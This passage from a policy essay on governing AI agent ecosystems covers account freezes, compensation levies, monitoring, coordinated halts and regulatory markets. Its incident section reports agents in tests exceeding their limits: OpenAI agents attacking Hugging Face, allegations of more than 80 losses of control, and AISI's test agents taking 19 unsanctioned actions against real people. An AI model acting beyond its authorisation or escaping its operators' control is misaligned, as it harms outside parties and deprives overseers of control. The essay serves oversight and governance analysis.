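Another option is to cut off rogue agents' money. Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures to freeze accounts linked to such agents, but warn that very strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where oversight is weaker. They therefore suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person has explicitly asked for them.

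People harmed by an AI agent may be unable to find an owner to sue. Britain handles the same problem in road accidents with a levy on motor insurers, which pays compensation to people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar levy on agent platforms or insurers could compensate the victims of untraceable agents, though careful owners would pay for the conduct of people who never joined the scheme.

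### Who saw, stopped and answered for two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 can be compared with the table. In both, agents in one organisation's internal tests went beyond their intended limits and acted against outsiders.

One was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents run by OpenAI and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

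Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* repeats a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face posted about it publicly. According to California's lawyers, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In none of these accounts did a regulator, registry or industry body detect the attack.

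Hugging Face, the victim, also had a poorer view of the attack than it might have had. It first tried to analyse its records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers and blocked the work. It then used a model on its own computers, and OpenAI later gave it access through a programme for vetted defenders. A voluntary network could approve such defenders before an attack, which would take little effort and help them see what is happening.

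Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them all off. The target of an attack can't tell whether stopping it in one place has stopped it everywhere. OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to contact the services' owners.

Courts may decide who answers for the attack. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details from investigators. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Boone's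 (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

The suit shows how a public authority can act for people who never dealt with the company. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count them differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests agents would probably matter more. The state sued four months after the attack, which is consistent with a regulator being better at securing redress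 than at halting harm.

The other incident involved a public body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes how it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

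AISI and the models' developers share responsibility for this incident. AISI ran the agents, gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, it also acknowledged that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution and hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought this unnecessary. The developers had trained the models, whose conduct was more severe than AISI expected. A body that people might want to put in charge of testing agents can therefore cause a failure itself, so another body needs the authority to investigate it. Britain's data protection regulator included AISI in its enquiries.

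Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and AISI detected its own agents' misconduct, but neither organisation has a column in the table. Outside authorities can require owners and likely targets to monitor their systems, but they can't easily monitor those systems themselves.

### Why monitoring the whole is hard to divide

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend on the best individual effort and others on the weakest. Joint testing is close to a best-effort good, because one arena that finds a flaw can warn everybody. Halting is closer to a weakest-link good, because a failure can continue through a single marketplace that stays open. Monitoring depends on the total effort and on whether anyone combines the findings.

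Suppose 1,000 households normally switch electricity supplier each hour on each of 25 marketplaces, with a standard deviation of 50. A fault then raises every count to 1,050. No operator would worry, because a count at least that high occurs by chance in about one hour in six. The total across all the marketplaces is normally 25,000, and if their fluctuations are independent, its standard deviation is 50 × √25 = 250. The fault raises the total to 26,250, which is five standard deviations above normal and would happen by chance less than once in a million hours.

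The marketplaces could share hourly totals like these without revealing any household's transactions. Collecting the data is easy to divide, but someone must decide what to count and add up the counts. Separate marketplaces could also miss the pattern if the same event, such as a cold evening, normally moves all their counts together, because the total would then vary more and the fault would stand out less.

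Totals don't reveal every danger. Tomašev and colleagues, whose work Reid and colleagues discuss, worry that specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous capability even if none is dangerous alone. For example, one agent might be good at writing software, another at renting computers and a third at moving money. Their proposed monitor would draw an interaction graph, with a point for each agent and a line wherever one agent influences another. An analyst would look for clusters where capability is becoming concentrated.

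A marketplace could draw this graph for its own users, but nobody is in a position to draw it for the open web. If an agent receives instructions on one service and follows them on another, each service records only half of the connection. The services' operators can't join the halves unless they know that both accounts belong to the same agent. With the pairwise identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose, only the registry's operator could match the accounts, and it would then learn far more about what people's agents do.

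Researchers are working on ways for organisations to combine what they know without sharing all their records, and to detect patterns from partial data. Reid and colleagues describe this work as early, and it isn't clear what kind of institution would run such a system. Tomašev and colleagues have suggested decentralised governance and "mission economies", in which markets of agents serve a common goal, but nobody has deployed either at scale.

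### What stock exchanges can teach about halts

American stock exchanges have different owners and compete for business, but they all stop trading under the same published rule. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops on every exchange for 15 minutes, unless the day is nearly over. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rule means that officials don't have to decide during a panic whether to stop trading, and no exchange can gain customers by staying open.

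Reid and colleagues treat these halts as the standard model for agents, and the model would work fairly well for the electricity price cycle. Marketplaces could combine their counts of switches between suppliers and all pause new switches when the total passed a published limit. Every marketplace would have to take part, because if only four of five paused, the households' agents could move to the fifth.

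It transfers less well to other failures. Regulators couldn't detect a skewed comparison tool by watching a single number like a share index. They know every stock exchange, but they may not know every channel agents use, since an agent can deal with strangers through a website or an email. If a faulty update has changed agents' memories or instructions, the problem would return as soon as they restart, so marketplaces would have to restore earlier versions as well as pause.

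Stopping in the middle of a task can do harm too. A trader who can't sell a share is still exposed to falls in its price. A purchasing agent that stops after paying for a washing machine but before confirming the delivery address may leave its owner with neither the money nor the machine. A safer pause would block new commitments but let agents complete or cancel existing ones, except when those commitments spread the failure.

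A pause also helps only if somebody uses it to find the cause. Human investors can read the news and reconsider during those 15 minutes. Agents that restart with the same information may repeat what they did before, so owners would need staff or diagnostic tools ready to respond.

A halt triggered at a known limit may also cause a rush to act before the limit is reached. China introduced such a halt for stock trading at the start of 2016. It took effect on two of the first four trading days, and China suspended it that week after critics said it encouraged investors to sell early. Market conditions were already poor, so the rule may not have caused the falls, but the episode is a reason to test a halt with agents that know the limit before relying on it.

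### A few shared parts inside a polycentric system

Often only part of a function needs to be common to the whole ecosystem. Several organisations could issue identities while sharing one check for duplicates. Marketplaces could do their own monitoring and send totals to a common body. Each could also keep its own off-switch but connect it to a common trigger. Courts, marketplaces and insurers could handle most claims, and a common fund could compensate victims who can't find a defendant.

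These shared parts would be small but powerful. Whoever set the trigger could stop rivals' business, and an outage at the body that added up the totals would leave everybody with an incomplete view. A second body could provide a backup, but the two would need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month and misses 10% of real failures, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before a halt, the monthly chance of a false halt falls to 0.01%, but they will miss 19% of real failures. If either can act alone, they will miss only 1% of failures, but the chance of a false halt rises to about 2%. The better rule depends on how much damage a false halt does compared with a missed failure.

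Hadfield proposes a different mixture of public and private authority, called a regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators to work out the technical rules that will achieve it.
3. Each AI company must choose one of these regulators and follow its rules.
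4. The government checks results and can suspend or remove the licence of a regulator whose methods fail.

For purchasing agents, the outcome might be that no more than one purchase in 100,000 exceeds the limits set by the agent's owner. One private regulator might require a fresh check of the limit before every payment, while another might require a cooling-off period. Officials would need to measure unauthorised purchases, but they wouldn't have to know which method was best. Competition would give private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and more effective methods.

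Hadfield compares this with FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a government agency's supervision. But FINRA is the only such body for brokers, and the agency approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes. In Hadfield's design, several private regulators would compete, so the government could remove one without leaving the industry unsupervised.

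Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as a tool's developer might choose cursory tests. Hadfield replies that leniency is limited because a private regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence and all its customers. She also argues that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, whose budgets depend on politics. Her argument about licences is convincing only if the government can detect failures and act on them without causing too much harm. If one private regulator supervised 70% of agents, removing its licence overnight could do as much damage as the failures it missed. Browser makers faced a similar problem with Symantec. The government could reduce this risk by limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to transfer their records, a measure Hadfield recommends.

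Regulatory markets are also better suited to overseeing individual agents than interactions between them. In the electricity example, every household agent and supplier could pass its own regulator's tests and the price cycle could still occur. The government would have to set an outcome for the whole market, such as a limit on price swings, and decide which private regulators had failed if swings exceeded it. The government could require all the regulators to share data, which Hadfield would allow, and to test their clients' agents together. The regulatory market could then improve testing methods while the regulators kept a shared view of how the agents interact.

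### A public authority as a backstop

A legislature could let voluntary bodies try first and intervene only if they fail. For example, it could give agent marketplaces two years to agree on a common halt and order a regulator to impose one if they didn't. The marketplaces would have a reason to agree, because the regulator's rule might suit them less. The history of the electricity grid suggests that the deadline matters, since decades passed between the blackout that led companies to adopt voluntary standards and the law that made standards compulsory.

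If the law set only a deadline, marketplaces might write a weak agreement just before it passed, so the law should also require tests of results. Marketplaces could hold a yearly drill in which a regulator measures how long each takes to stop and checks whether agents can continue elsewhere. If too many marketplaces failed, the regulator would take over the rule.

Disclosure could work the same way. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards" reporting how models behave in use, including how often agents try to escape their limits. They expect one company's example to put pressure on the others, and they don't rule out legislation later. The dispute over whether OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents or should have disclosed more than 80 suggests that a public authority would need the power to check such reports even if publishing them were voluntary.

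### Blurred responsibility and duplicated cost

Critics of mixed designs argue that when several bodies share a task, each can blame another for neglecting it. The 2003 blackout showed that this danger is real. A partial remedy is to let several bodies act but hold one named body accountable if none does. For instance, any directory could withdraw the comparison tool, but the one that first listed it would have to respond to complaints within an hour.

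A single authority wouldn't remove the problem either, because it would still share responsibility with owners, developers and the people who test agents. AISI's incident involved a misconfigured test and models that behaved worse than their tester expected, and putting AISI in charge of the whole ecosystem wouldn't have made it easier to divide the blame. The objection is strongest for halts, because they leave no time to argue about who should act. A mixed design therefore needs to specify in advance what triggers a halt and what each operator must do.

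Duplication also costs money. If four authorities each demanded their own $20,000 test, a developer would pay $80,000. If they agreed on a common test and each spent $1,000 reviewing the result, the total cost would fall to $24,000. But a mistake in the common test would then affect all four.

Some duplication is worth paying for. Suppose a directory faces two malicious updates a year, each of which would cause $1 million in damage if it got through. If its first check misses one in ten, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A second check that also misses one in ten would reduce the loss to $20,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first's, so the second check would be worth up to $180,000 a year.
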